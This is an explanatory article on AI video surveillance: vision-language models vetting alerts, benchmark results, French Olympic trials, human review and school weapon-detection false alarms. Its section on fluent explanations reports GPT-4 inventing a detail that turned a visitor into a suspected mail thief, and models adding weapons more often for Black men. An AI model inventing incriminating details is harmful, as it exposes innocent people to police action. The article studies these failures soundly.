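A conventional detector learns each of its categories from labelled pictures. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these into a form that the language model can process together with words. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models *VESSI* tested, has this design. The language model has learned from its training text that cleaners use buckets and that benches stay where they are. In Stanley's example, such a model might find a zebra in a video without ever having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes.

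Developers are very optimistic about this change. Stanley quotes the head of Ambient.ai, a security analytics company, who said it solved all the problems that had kept older analytics from being adopted on a large scale. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind expected general models to replace many specialised ones, which he called very rigid. Ambient.ai claims on its page *VLM Reasoning* that models built for security interpret intent and context better than general ones. Milestone says its video summaries significantly reduce false-alarm fatigue, according to SDM's *Milestone's Latest Vision Language Model Release Powers New Video Summarization Tool* (2025). These are sellers' claims, and none is a measurement of the share of alerts that are false.

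### One alert, step by step

Suppose a station's software reports a bucket that has stood alone in a corridor for a minute while a cleaner mops the floor four metres away. In the hybrid design that NVIDIA describes, the alert triggers a question that the operator has written for a vision-language model, and the model then confirms or rejects the alert. The question might read, "Is there an unattended bag or parcel? Cleaning equipment near a cleaner is normal."

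The system first selects frames from the video. If they all come from after the cleaner has walked round the corner, the model has no evidence that a cleaner was there. If the system takes one frame per second, it can also miss the moment somebody puts something down.

The model may then describe the frames: "A yellow bucket stands by the wall. A person in a green tabard is mopping." Perception errors can occur at this step, such as mistaking the bucket for a bag. The model's general knowledge can also cause errors. Because buckets and cleaners usually go together, it may describe anyone holding a pole near a bucket as a cleaner.

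The model then applies the operator's instruction and judges that there is no unattended bag. It could apply the exception too broadly and ignore a rucksack next to the bucket.

Finally, the model outputs an explanation of its answer: "The bucket belongs to the cleaner." This is probably true, but no frame shows who owns the bucket. The explanation is also generated text, not a record of the calculations that produced the answer, so a wrong answer can come with a sensible reason. Some systems leave out the description and the explanation. *VESSI* asks only for a yes or no, which is faster but leaves the reviewer only the frame to check.

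### Whether to call the police

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested judgements of this kind on three models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The study used 928 videos from Amazon Ring home cameras, which the owners had posted on Ring's Neighbors app in 2019. Each video showed one person, and paid annotators found an actual or attempted theft or break-in in 39 per cent of them. In the rest, people waited at the door, left, or talked to the resident.

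The researchers gave each model up to ten frames per video and asked in separate prompts whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. They repeated each question three times. The table shows how often the models answered yes, leaving out GPT-4's refusals.

| Answer | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening (all videos) | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
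| Call the police (all videos) | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Call the police (videos without a crime) | 12% | 39% | 43% |

The models' answers rarely identified a crime in progress but often recommended calling the police. GPT-4 refused to answer the police question 2,246 times out of 2,784, so its figures cover only a minority of the videos.

Claude recommended calling the police almost as often for videos without a crime as for videos with one. The reported counts imply that it did so for about 47 per cent of videos with a crime and 43 per cent of those without, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Gemini's ratio was about 1.5. If one visitor in 100 were a thief, a recommendation from Gemini would raise the probability of theft from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

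The models' answers also differed. GPT-4 and Claude gave different types of answer on 77 per cent of videos, Gemini and Claude on 65 per cent, and GPT-4 and Gemini on 30 per cent. These figures count an ambiguous answer as a separate type, so not every difference is a contradiction. Chance variation explains little of the difference, since repeated runs of one model differed on at most 10 per cent of videos. The models seem to have responded to different things. With other factors held constant, Claude was less likely to recommend calling the police for a vehicle break-in than for someone waiting at a front door. But all three models were more likely to recommend calling the police for videos filmed at night.

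Recommendations also varied by neighbourhood, although the prompts did not mention it. With the activity, time of day and other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police in areas with a larger share of white residents. For GPT-4, the estimated difference between an area with no white residents and an entirely white one was 31 percentage points. But in videos that showed a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white areas (65 per cent) than in others (52 per cent). In videos that showed no crime, no model's rate of recommending the police differed significantly between the two kinds of area. No model was significantly more likely to recommend the police for people with darker skin.

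The prompt may have caused some of the unnecessary recommendations to call the police, because it told the models that the video showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which already suggests that something is wrong. The videos were also unusual, since people had chosen to share them on an app devoted largely to crime and safety. Whether to call the police is partly a matter of values, so recommending it for a video without a crime is not a false positive in the same sense as reporting a puddle as a bag.

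All three models have since been replaced. Someone would need to ask current models the same two questions before assuming that they are just as inconsistent.

### False alarms from newer models

The best evidence on more recent models concerns accidents rather than crime. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on 481 videos in which an accident was about to happen and 259 harmless ones. Every 0.3 seconds, a model received the last three seconds of video and decided whether to warn. It also received its own written summary of earlier events, so a mistake in an early summary could affect later decisions.

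Claude Opus 4.7 raised at least one warning in 47 per cent of the harmless videos. The rate was 82 per cent for harmless driving videos but only 23 per cent for those from home and surveillance cameras. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash, while dangers at home, such as open flames, tend to look unusual in themselves.

Even 23 per cent is a lot for a control room. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 35 of the 154 harmless home and surveillance videos, which last about two hours in total. If a waiting period merged all the warnings in a video into one alert, there would be about 17 false alerts an hour. A real camera would probably produce fewer, because nothing happens in front of it for much of the day.

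Across the 13 models, those that gave more useful warnings also tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers conclude that the models differ mostly in how readily they warn, like the same detector set to different thresholds. This may be too pessimistic about home cameras, where Claude Opus 4.7's first warning came at the right time in 56 per cent of the risky videos and it raised a false alarm in 23 per cent of the harmless ones. On driving videos, the corresponding figures were 6 and 82 per cent.

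*VESSI* measured false alarms in crime footage, but it tested four older open models of about seven billion parameters each. Its researchers, two of whom work for the security company CY4GATE, checked 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand. They asked the models whether each frame showed the type of crime in the video's label. In a separate test, they asked the models about 13 types of crime in 50 normal videos.

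| Model | "Yes" when the crime was visible | "Yes" to other frames in crime videos | "Yes" to frames in normal videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

InstructBLIP found nearly every crime because it answered yes to nearly everything in the crime videos. Qwen2.5-VL was far more selective but missed three quarters of the frames in which a crime was visible. Its false-positive rate also depended heavily on the choice of harmless footage. The model was about 90 times as likely to give a wrong "yes" in a crime video as in a normal one, probably because the harmless frames in a crime video show the moments before and after the crime, often with the same people in the same place.

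The 0.07 per cent rate for normal videos is closer to what most cameras would produce. At one frame per second, or 86,400 frames a day, that is about 60 false detections per camera each day for each type of crime, before repeats are merged.

Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found that too few alerts can be as much of a problem as too many. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite one- to three-second clips from two collections, including ShanghaiTech, and asked whether each contained anomalous behaviour. With one general prompt and three-second clips from ShanghaiTech, every clip the model flagged was a real anomaly, but it found only 4 per cent of the anomalies. When the prompt also listed the kinds of anomaly in the collection, the model found 53 per cent, but precision fell to 81 per cent.

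The precision of 81 per cent would be lower on a live camera, where anomalies are much rarer. If a third of the test clips were anomalous, for instance, that result would mean the model flagged about one in 16 harmless clips. A live camera produces 28,800 three-second clips a day, so at the same rate the model would make about 1,800 false detections daily.

*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that models call scenes normal too readily, often failing to recognise crime in surveillance video and describing it in softened terms. It attributes this partly to training data, in which safe, everyday scenes are much more common than crimes. It proposes a dialogue in which one model describes the video as a "witness" and another asks follow-up questions as a "detective". This could uncover missed crimes, but a model told to look for a crime may also report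 one where there is none.

Independent tests of finished products are harder to find. Stanley quotes one by IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, of a security company's new product based on a vision-language model. IPVM found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". This suggests that performance is uneven, but customers can't use it to estimate how many false alerts they would get.

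### The same act in two places

These tests do not show whether a model understands that an act can be normal in one place and wrong in another. *CueBench* was designed to test this, with 2,950 YouTube videos labelled by event, scene and relevant details. For example, climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear but not without it.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the better of the ten existing general-purpose models. It scored 60 out of 100 for recognising the scene, but only 38 for the event and 20 for the details. The scores measure how closely an answer matches the label in meaning, so they are not percentages of videos. The low score for details matters because a detail such as a safety rope or a green light often determines whether an act is normal. A model that recognises the cliff and the climber but misses the rope will misjudge the scene, however thoroughly its training covered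 climbing.

In *CueBench*, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 22 when asked to mark the periods containing an anomaly. This score is the overlap between the marked and the correct periods, divided by the total time that either covers. A small model with three billion parameters scored 35 after the researchers trained it on their own examples. Training helps, but the result was still far from reliable. Gemini 1.5 Flash was old when *CueBench* appeared in November 2025, and current models may do much better. The test is a better guide to missed anomalies than to false alerts, because only 194 of its 1,443 combinations of event, scene and details are normal.

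An operator can supply some of the context in words. In an example from *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025), a model misjudged a video when asked an abstract question but judged it correctly when the prompt named actions such as "punching". *Linguistic Relative Policy Optimization for Video Anomaly Reasoning* (2026) gives the model written rules that fit the scene, such as treating an explosion in an industrial setting as an anomaly.

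Writing rules like these is much easier than collecting new training data, but the rules can be too broad. A quarry that blasts rock every Tuesday at noon would need an exception to the explosion rule, and somebody would have to remove it if the schedule changed. The wording of a question can also have unexpected effects. When one version of the question in *VESSI* asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the frames. The system raised no alert for these answers, so both false alarms and detections fell.

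### Wrong details in a fluent explanation

When a conventional detector mistakes a puddle for a bag, it draws a rectangle around the puddle, and an operator can see the mistake. A vision-language model may write that a man has left a black holdall by the ticket machine and hurried away. This description is more useful if it is true, but if it is false, the operator has to disprove an account of what happened.

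When Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a crime was happening in one video, it answered no, because the person was only standing near the door with some papers. When they asked whether to call the police, it answered yes and described the papers as what looked like someone else's mail. The annotators had recorded a visitor waiting for the resident to answer the door. Both explanations were convincing, but the second added a detail that made an ordinary visit look like theft.

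Invented details may not affect everyone equally. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fraser and Kiritchenko in which models captioned AI-generated images of crime-related scenes. The models were more likely to invent weapons when the person shown was a Black man.

More recent models also get details wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its first warning at the right time in 31 per cent of the risky videos, but got both the timing and the danger right in only 20 per cent. Across all the models, 43 per cent of correctly timed first warnings named the wrong danger. About a third of these errors involved naming the wrong kind of thing, such as a pedestrian when the danger was a car running a red light. The pedestrian may well have been in the video, so such errors do not always mean that the model invented something. Zhao and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus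 4.6, to sort the errors, and it may have made mistakes too.

An explanation can also make a real event look harmless. In one *CueBench* example, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL described a scene that included vandalism as "a peaceful protest or demonstration". If a system had used this model to check alerts, it would have rejected a correct one and given a plausible reason.

Stanley warns that these models may become just reliable enough for people to stop checking them, which could lead to false accusations. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it is plausible, because a reviewer who reads "man conceals stolen mail" before opening the video has been told what to look for. Showing the explanation only after the reviewer has viewed the frames and made a judgement would reduce this risk but take more time.

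### Speed, price and the next models

Some of the obstacles are practical and may not last. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds to process each three-second window, and Claude Opus 4.7 would have cost up to $12,000 a day for one camera. Stanley put the cost of Google's Gemini in 2025 at about 10 cents per hour of video, or $2.40 a day. The cost evidently depends heavily on the model and on how often the system queries it.

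Hybrids are appealing because of the high price. The $12,000 assumes 28,800 queries a day, or about 42 cents each. If older software raised 100 alerts a day and the expensive model checked only those, the bill would be about $42 a day. But the expensive model would never receive the events that the older software missed.

A smaller model is another way to save money. Security Sales & Integration's *How Vision System AIs Are Shifting from Classification to Understanding* reports that models running on the camera typically have up to four billion parameters. The models in *VESSI* had about seven billion, and the leading commercial models are probably much larger. A good result for Claude or Gemini is therefore weak evidence of what a model inside a camera can do.

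Researchers have some reason to expect progress. Targeted training improved results in *CueBench* and in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (October 2026), which tested 12 models on tasks such as warning of risks. But the second paper found a persistent gap between understanding video and giving useful help, and it advises against using its test to justify deployment in surveillance. Tests are also becoming more realistic. Clemson University describes VANTAGE-Bench, a new set of tests for fixed cameras, and points out that many older tests used multiple-choice questions. Such questions include the correct answer among the options, but surveillance staff have no list of answers to choose from.

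### What the footage does not contain

By the earlier estimate, software that recognised and ignored furniture, cleaning equipment and reflections would have cut SNCF's object alerts during the Olympics from 270 to 60. None of the tests described here shows that current models could do this without also dismissing real bags, though it is possible in principle.

Improving the model cannot reveal facts that aren't in the footage. If a woman takes a bicycle from a rack, a model can describe the bicycle, the lock and her key, and infer that she probably owns it. But she may have borrowed the bicycle or stolen the key. A good model would flag what the footage doesn't establish, but Gemini 1.0 did this in 90 per cent of its answers about crime in Jain and colleagues' test, too often to be very useful.

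### Adding facts from elsewhere

An obvious remedy is to connect the model to other sources of information. In *Vision language models for Milestone XProtect*, the company visionplatform.ai advertises a product that compares camera events with access-control records, procedures and past events to explain whether an alarm is valid. This is the seller's description, not a test result, but the potential gain is easy to calculate.

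Suppose 200 people use an office's side door at night in a month, and one is an intruder. If the system raised an alert for every person, 0.5 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Now suppose it raises an alert only if nobody has just used a badge at the door. If 98 per cent of employees use their badge and 5 per cent of intruders have a stolen one, it would raise about four false alerts a month and still have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the intruder. About 19 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

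In this example, the gain comes entirely from the badge reader. A simple rule could compare the two records without a vision-language model. The model would be more useful for unstructured information, such as an email saying that two electricians will arrive after eight and use the side door. It could connect the email with two people carrying toolboxes, a connection that would be hard to write as a rule.

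However, a model that has the records may still misinterpret them. *SmartBench* (Zou, 2026) gave 13 language models records of smart-home device states and asked them to identify anomalies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 66 per cent of cases when the anomaly did not depend on context, and in 58 per cent when it did. These were device records rather than video, but a system that combines cameras with other data would have to make the same kind of judgement.

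The records can also be wrong or incomplete. A badge record shows that somebody used a card, but not who, and an employee may hold the door open for a stranger. A staff rota may be out of date. If the clocks on the camera and the badge reader differ by two minutes, the system could match a badge record to the wrong person. Linking video to some records may also be illegal, as linking it to other personal data files was in the French trial.

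Searching other linked cameras for a suitcase's owner would carry the same risks of mismatches and tracking as the appearance searches that SNCF and RATP wanted to test.

A system could also question people through a loudspeaker. If someone were trying car doors in a garage, it could ask them to press their key, and the camera could record their car's lights flashing. This would be better evidence than a yes to "Are you looking for your car?", which a thief could also give. It would settle many cases without sending a guard, although a driver whose key battery was flat would still look suspicious. The loudspeaker would also question every harmless person whom the software flagged, about ten people a day by the earlier estimate for a garage with 1,000 daily visitors.

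## What human review catches and what it misses

Human reviewers can use information beyond the footage that triggered an alert. They may know when a station's cleaner comes, and they can look at a suitcase from another camera. If they can't tell from the screen whether a woman trying car doors is a thief, they can send a guard to ask her before deciding.

A human reviewer can also find a cause that nobody thought to program the software to detect. The Comité d'évaluation recounts that during the Olympics, something damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes on three successive nights. The Paris police considered using software to detect anyone who approached at night, but this was not strictly within the law and the paperwork would have taken too long. Somebody watched the footage instead and found that a stone marten had caused the damage. Software set to report only people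 might have missed the animal, and the police might have kept watching for a person.

### How French operators checked alerts

RATP's reviewers used adjacent cameras to see the scene from another angle, and the system kept recordings for 24 hours so they could replay the moment of the alert. When in doubt, they checked in pairs and consulted the security control room. Staff then filled in an alarm sheet and, if necessary, sent station employees or a security team.

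How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether either reviewer can refer an alert or both must agree. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly dismiss one real event in five, independently of the other. Together they would lose 1 real event in 25 if either could refer an alert, but 9 in 25 if both had to agree, which is worse than one reviewer working alone. The real gain from letting either reviewer refer an alert would be smaller, because two colleagues at the same screen influence each other. RATP also used pairs only for doubtful alerts, so an alert that one person confidently dismissed by mistake was not reviewed again.

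The two railway companies disagreed about whether the software should mark the object or person that had set off an alert. RATP would have liked it to. SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without the software influencing them, although they sometimes had trouble finding the cause of an alert. A rectangle around the cause saves time but also influences how staff interpret the picture, so a button that shows it on request would be a reasonable compromise.

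SNCF did not use the software at stations where nobody could respond in time. If someone is crossing the tracks and the nearest guard is several minutes away, confirming the alert does little good. At Vaires-sur-Marne, by contrast, the police had bicycle patrols nearby and used drones to check alerts more quickly.

### Fourteen referrals or sixty-two

RATP recorded 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, and its reviewers referred 14 of them, or one in 112, to the security control room. For the Paralympics, the Comité d'évaluation reports 472 alerts and seven referrals. It also reports that RATP referred 62 cases, without giving a period. If the 62 cover the whole trial, the other 41 came from RATP's six remaining events, which included concerts. This is plausible, since fewer security staff would have been in the stations then, but the committee does not break the figure down.

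According to the committee, only a few of the 62 cases led to action by station staff or a security team, but RATP's contribution to the committee's report calls all 62 "operational interventions". The committee's description is safer to use, because a referral may end with someone in the control room looking at a screen and deciding to do nothing.

We can't judge the reviewers' accuracy from the low referral rate, because by RATP's apparent definition of relevance, an alert that a reviewer wrongly dismissed would count as irrelevant. To find such mistakes, a second person would have to recheck a large sample of dismissed alerts. Even if RATP had rechecked 300 of the 1,555 correct alerts that its reviewers did not refer and found no mistakes, there could still have been about a dozen among the rest, almost as many as there were referrals.

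### An alert every 30 seconds

At the Cannes film festival, the Videtics software raised 37,194 alerts on 17 cameras in 13 days, or about one every 30 seconds. One municipal police officer per shift had to handle them in a room separate from the main video centre, while keeping a log by hand. The officers handled 25,639 alerts, and none required anyone to intervene on the ground. If the shifts ran around the clock and the officers took no breaks, they had about 44 seconds for each alert.

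The table compares this load with that of the railway companies. The daily figures are calculated from the totals that the Comité d'évaluation reports.

| Trial | Video feeds analysed at once | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cannes, film festival | 17 | about 2,860 |
| RATP, Olympics | up to 300 | about 104 |
| SNCF, all events | up to 300 | about 28 |

The officers in Cannes called the system unsustainable and even discouraging. At SNCF, where operators received about a hundredth as many alerts, five of the six who answered an internal survey wanted the trials to continue. The committee warns that too many false positives make operators lose trust in the software.

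Nobody handled the other 11,555 alerts in Cannes. Probably few of them mattered, since none of the 25,639 that officers handled required a colleague on the ground. But if one had shown a real attack, the police would have missed it even though the software had detected it.

For the later events in Cannes, the town raised the threshold and gave officers an electronic log and several screens, so they could do other work between alerts. It also gave them a way to report technical faults. A reviewer's workload depends on the workstation and the paperwork as well as on the software.

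### Attention and trust in experiments

Psychologists measured how well people watch for rare events long before anyone sold video analytics. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and respond whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three half-hours.

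Software that alerts operators when there is something to see should spare them this kind of watching, but only if they notice the alerts. Paris police staff asked for a sound with each alert so that the operator would not have to watch the alert screen all the time.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked participants to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

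RATP's reviewers were looking for something about equally rare, since they considered 14 of 2,085 Olympic alerts relevant, or 0.7 per cent. If they too had missed 30 per cent of the relevant alerts, there would have been 20, and they would have dismissed six. These figures are only illustrative, because the reviewers could consult other cameras and colleagues, while the participants in the experiment had a single picture.

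Repeated false alarms affect whether people respond at all. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the participants responded to roughly the same proportion of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell the alarms apart, because when only a quarter are true, it means ignoring about three quarters of the real ones. A reviewer whose main job is to check alerts may be more diligent than someone busy with another task, but the officers in Cannes had reason to expect the next alert to be worthless.

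The opposite mistake is automation bias, or relying too much on the software. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave participants a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, participants who had it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, participants followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their other instruments contradicted it.

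In a control room, the same habit could lead operators to accept a wrong label or to stop looking at cameras that have raised no alert. The Cannes police seem to have had the second danger in mind when they advised against automating everything. They wanted officers to keep their skills by having to make frequent checks themselves.

More accurate software may not make reviewers more careful. People learn to dismiss alerts when nearly all are false and to accept them when nearly all are correct. But the experiments used artificial tasks and the French trial did not measure either habit, so we don't know how large these effects are among trained surveillance staff.

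### Behaviour detection at airports

Reviewers can correct the software only on judgements they make better than it does. They are clearly better at recognising a bench, but it is much less clear that they can tell from demeanour whether someone is planning a crime.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employed officers at airports to look for signs of stress, fear or deception in passengers. In *TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. According to these analyses, people who rely on behavioural signs detect deception no better, or only slightly better, than chance. The TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007. The Department of Homeland Security, the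 TSA's parent department, rejected the recommendation to limit the programme's funding.

Many of the studies were about lying, so the finding, like the earlier review of research on facial movements, is weaker evidence about whole sequences of action. But it is still evidence against relying on human review to correct software that flags people for looking nervous. If the reviewer's opinion counts as confirmation, the alert will seem better founded than it is.

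### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three friends waited for a ride home. Gun-detection software made by Omnilert and connected to the school's cameras flagged the bag as a possible weapon. Allen later said he had been holding the bag with two hands and one finger out, ABC 17 News reported.

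People reviewed the alert at two stages. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's staff check alerts before school security personnel receive them. In this case, a spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had verified and forwarded it within seconds (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*). A police officer showed the picture to Allen, who thought it looked like a bag of chips, The Baltimore Banner reported.

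The school district's reviewers also decided it was not a gun. The times in the table come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert for review |
| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two district safety managers and a school-safety facilitator working with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
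| 7.17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Under the district's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the matter. But principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, for information only. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the principal had seen the alert but missed the cancellation. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an article by Ars Technica, adds that she had received no training on Omnilert. She had written that the object "might not" be a weapon, but the report the police were responding to did not include this doubt.

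According to the lawsuit that the four teenagers filed in November 2026, at least six police cars came, and officers got out with their guns drawn, made the teenagers kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers at the school who doubted the alert, which the district's reviewers had cancelled 17 minutes earlier.

The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the inspector general found 99 per cent of the district's Omnilert alerts to be false positives. UA.News puts the figure at more than 99 per cent and says these alerts were false and did not require a police response. Cancelling an alert was therefore normal. The district's reviewers did their part well, dealing with this alert within two minutes even though they had presumably seen many false ones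 before.

The weak point was that people with no role in the review received the alert before the reviewers had finished. If the district had sent principals only validated alerts, the principal would have had nothing to report. But in a real shooting, this policy would have delayed her warning by a minute or two.

The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year, sending alerts to fewer people, and using Omnilert's app, which should make a cancellation harder to miss. The district promised reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns to its senior safety staff. Sending alerts to fewer people seems more dependable than training, because it works even when somebody forgets what they were taught.

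### The clarinet in Oviedo

Human review reached the right answer at Kenwood, but not at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. On 9 December 2025, software from the company ZeroEyes flagged a boy in a hallway there. He was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, and was holding a clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to a police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, 2025).

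ZeroEyes has people with military or police experience review images before it sends an alert. In this case, the reviewers confirmed the potential threat and alerted the police, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025). The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched classrooms without finding the suspect. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). The officer found the boy in the band room, where students were hiding, and the police took no further action.

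The dispatchers' correction suggests that ZeroEyes' reviewers could have recognised the clarinet if they had taken longer, although the two reviews are not quite comparable. By the time the dispatchers looked, an officer had already searched classrooms and heard no commotion. WKMG News 6 also describes them as reviewing the school's cameras, so they may have seen more than the one image.

ZeroEyes does not accept that it made an error. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that it was better to send the police than not, and that school officials and police chiefs want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". The district's superintendent said the system had worked as intended.

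This position follows from how the company weighs the two mistakes. If a reviewer considers ignoring an attacker 1,000 times as bad as locking down a school for nothing, the reviewer should send the police whenever the chance of a real attack is greater than about 1 in 1,000. Under this rule, a reviewer will forward alerts for almost anything that resembles a gun, so review will remove only the most obvious false positives. The threshold should be higher if an armed response could itself endanger the child with the clarinet, as the events at Kenwood suggest it can.

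Chad Marlow of the ACLU, quoted by The Washington Post, likewise argues that reviewers who get a computer alert saying there is a gun and seconds may matter will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. This is his opinion about the case, but it agrees with the experiments on automation bias.

ZeroEyes' reviewers work at the company's headquarters, so they would not normally know that a Florida school was holding a dress-up day, though a teacher would. A call to the school office might have settled the question, but it would have taken time, and a costume does not prove that the object is harmless. It would be better for the school to tell the company about such days in advance, so that reviewers could look more carefully at costumes and props without dismissing them.

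TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off a product called Wi-AI after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school was one of several that had agreed to help train it. The product's name suggests that it uses wireless signals instead of cameras, so the case may have little bearing on video. But it shows that a customer can respond to repeated false alerts by switching off the detector instead of reviewing them.

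### Events that never reach a reviewer

Human review can't catch an event the software missed. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed another student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville and then killed himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but raised no alert for a reviewer to check, because the gun was not visible to the cameras it was analysing, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even an alert at the first shot would probably have come too late.

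Human review can only lower the number of real events detected by the software that lead to action. If the software detects 80 per cent of real events and reviewers correctly pass on 90 per cent of those, the two together catch 72 per cent. Reviewers also remove false alerts. Whether this is worth the lost detections depends on how many false alerts they remove and what would happen to the people wrongly flagged if nobody checked.

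The argument for the software is that people would miss far more without it. SNCF's operators can't watch all its cameras, and according to the regional transport authority, ordinary video surveillance in the Paris region mostly serves to check alarms that come from elsewhere. RATP told the Comité d'évaluation that the software had revealed many intrusions on the tracks that its staff would not normally have known about. This is a good argument for using software to choose which cameras people look at, but it is weaker if operators rely on the alerts and stop looking for anything else, as the participants in the flight experiment did.

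Nobody in the French trial directly compared staff who received alerts with staff who had only the video. An operator could do this by staging the same events for both groups and counting how many each group found.

### Who answers for a mistake

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask, and that the policies then make faulty software look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

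The 2023 law behind the French trial set out a principle of human primacy, which allows the software to work only under human supervision. When SNCF staff fined the person in the closed tunnel, the official record named the video operator who had seen the offence but did not mention the software. The Comité d'évaluation explains that the record was written this way because a human had made the observation. That is accurate, and the person really was in the tunnel. But if an alert led an operator to misjudge what someone was doing, a record like this would show only the operator's mistake.

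After the Kenwood incident, Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed", and the district's superintendent said much the same, according to CBS News. Both could point out that the alert had been cancelled. Yet the software, the list of recipients and the principal's message together brought armed police to four teenagers. Calling each part a success makes it hard to see who should have prevented this.

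Green's criticism applies less well to RATP's reviewers, who dismissed nearly all the alerts they received, so they were clearly doing more than approving what the software reported. His proposal is also more demanding than a ban on fully automatic decisions. Before the public can review a plan, he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. For video surveillance, this would mean testing the reviewers as well as the software.

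### What reviewers need

A control room can estimate in advance whether its reviewers will have enough time to check each alert. If a proper check with adjacent cameras takes two minutes, one person can do at most 30 an hour. The Cannes festival produced about 119 alerts an hour, so it would have needed four people at all times and more at busy moments. A town that can't spare that many people has to use fewer cameras or raise the alert threshold and miss more events.

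A cancellation must also reach everyone who received the alert. At Kenwood, the reviewers could cancel the alert but had no way to make sure that the principal had noticed. The simplest solution is to review alerts before sending them to anyone else. If that delay would be too dangerous, the cancellation should be at least as conspicuous as the alert, and the police dispatcher should check the alert's status before sending officers.

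Context can come from other cameras, a list of expected events or a colleague at the scene. Another camera would have helped with the suitcase whose owner was out of frame, and a note about the dress-up day would have helped with the clarinet. Reviewers also need to know what the software tends to get wrong. RATP's training on this took about an hour, while SNCF's took six, including a two-hour ethics session that the company had added itself.

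Someone has to record the errors. RATP kept a log of malfunctions at the workstation, analysed each one with its technical team, and reviewed them with the supplier whenever it adjusted the settings. The product did not log alerts automatically, so the Paris police had to enter each one in a separate spreadsheet, which they found very burdensome. A useful record would include the reviewer's decision, how long it took, and what actually happened.

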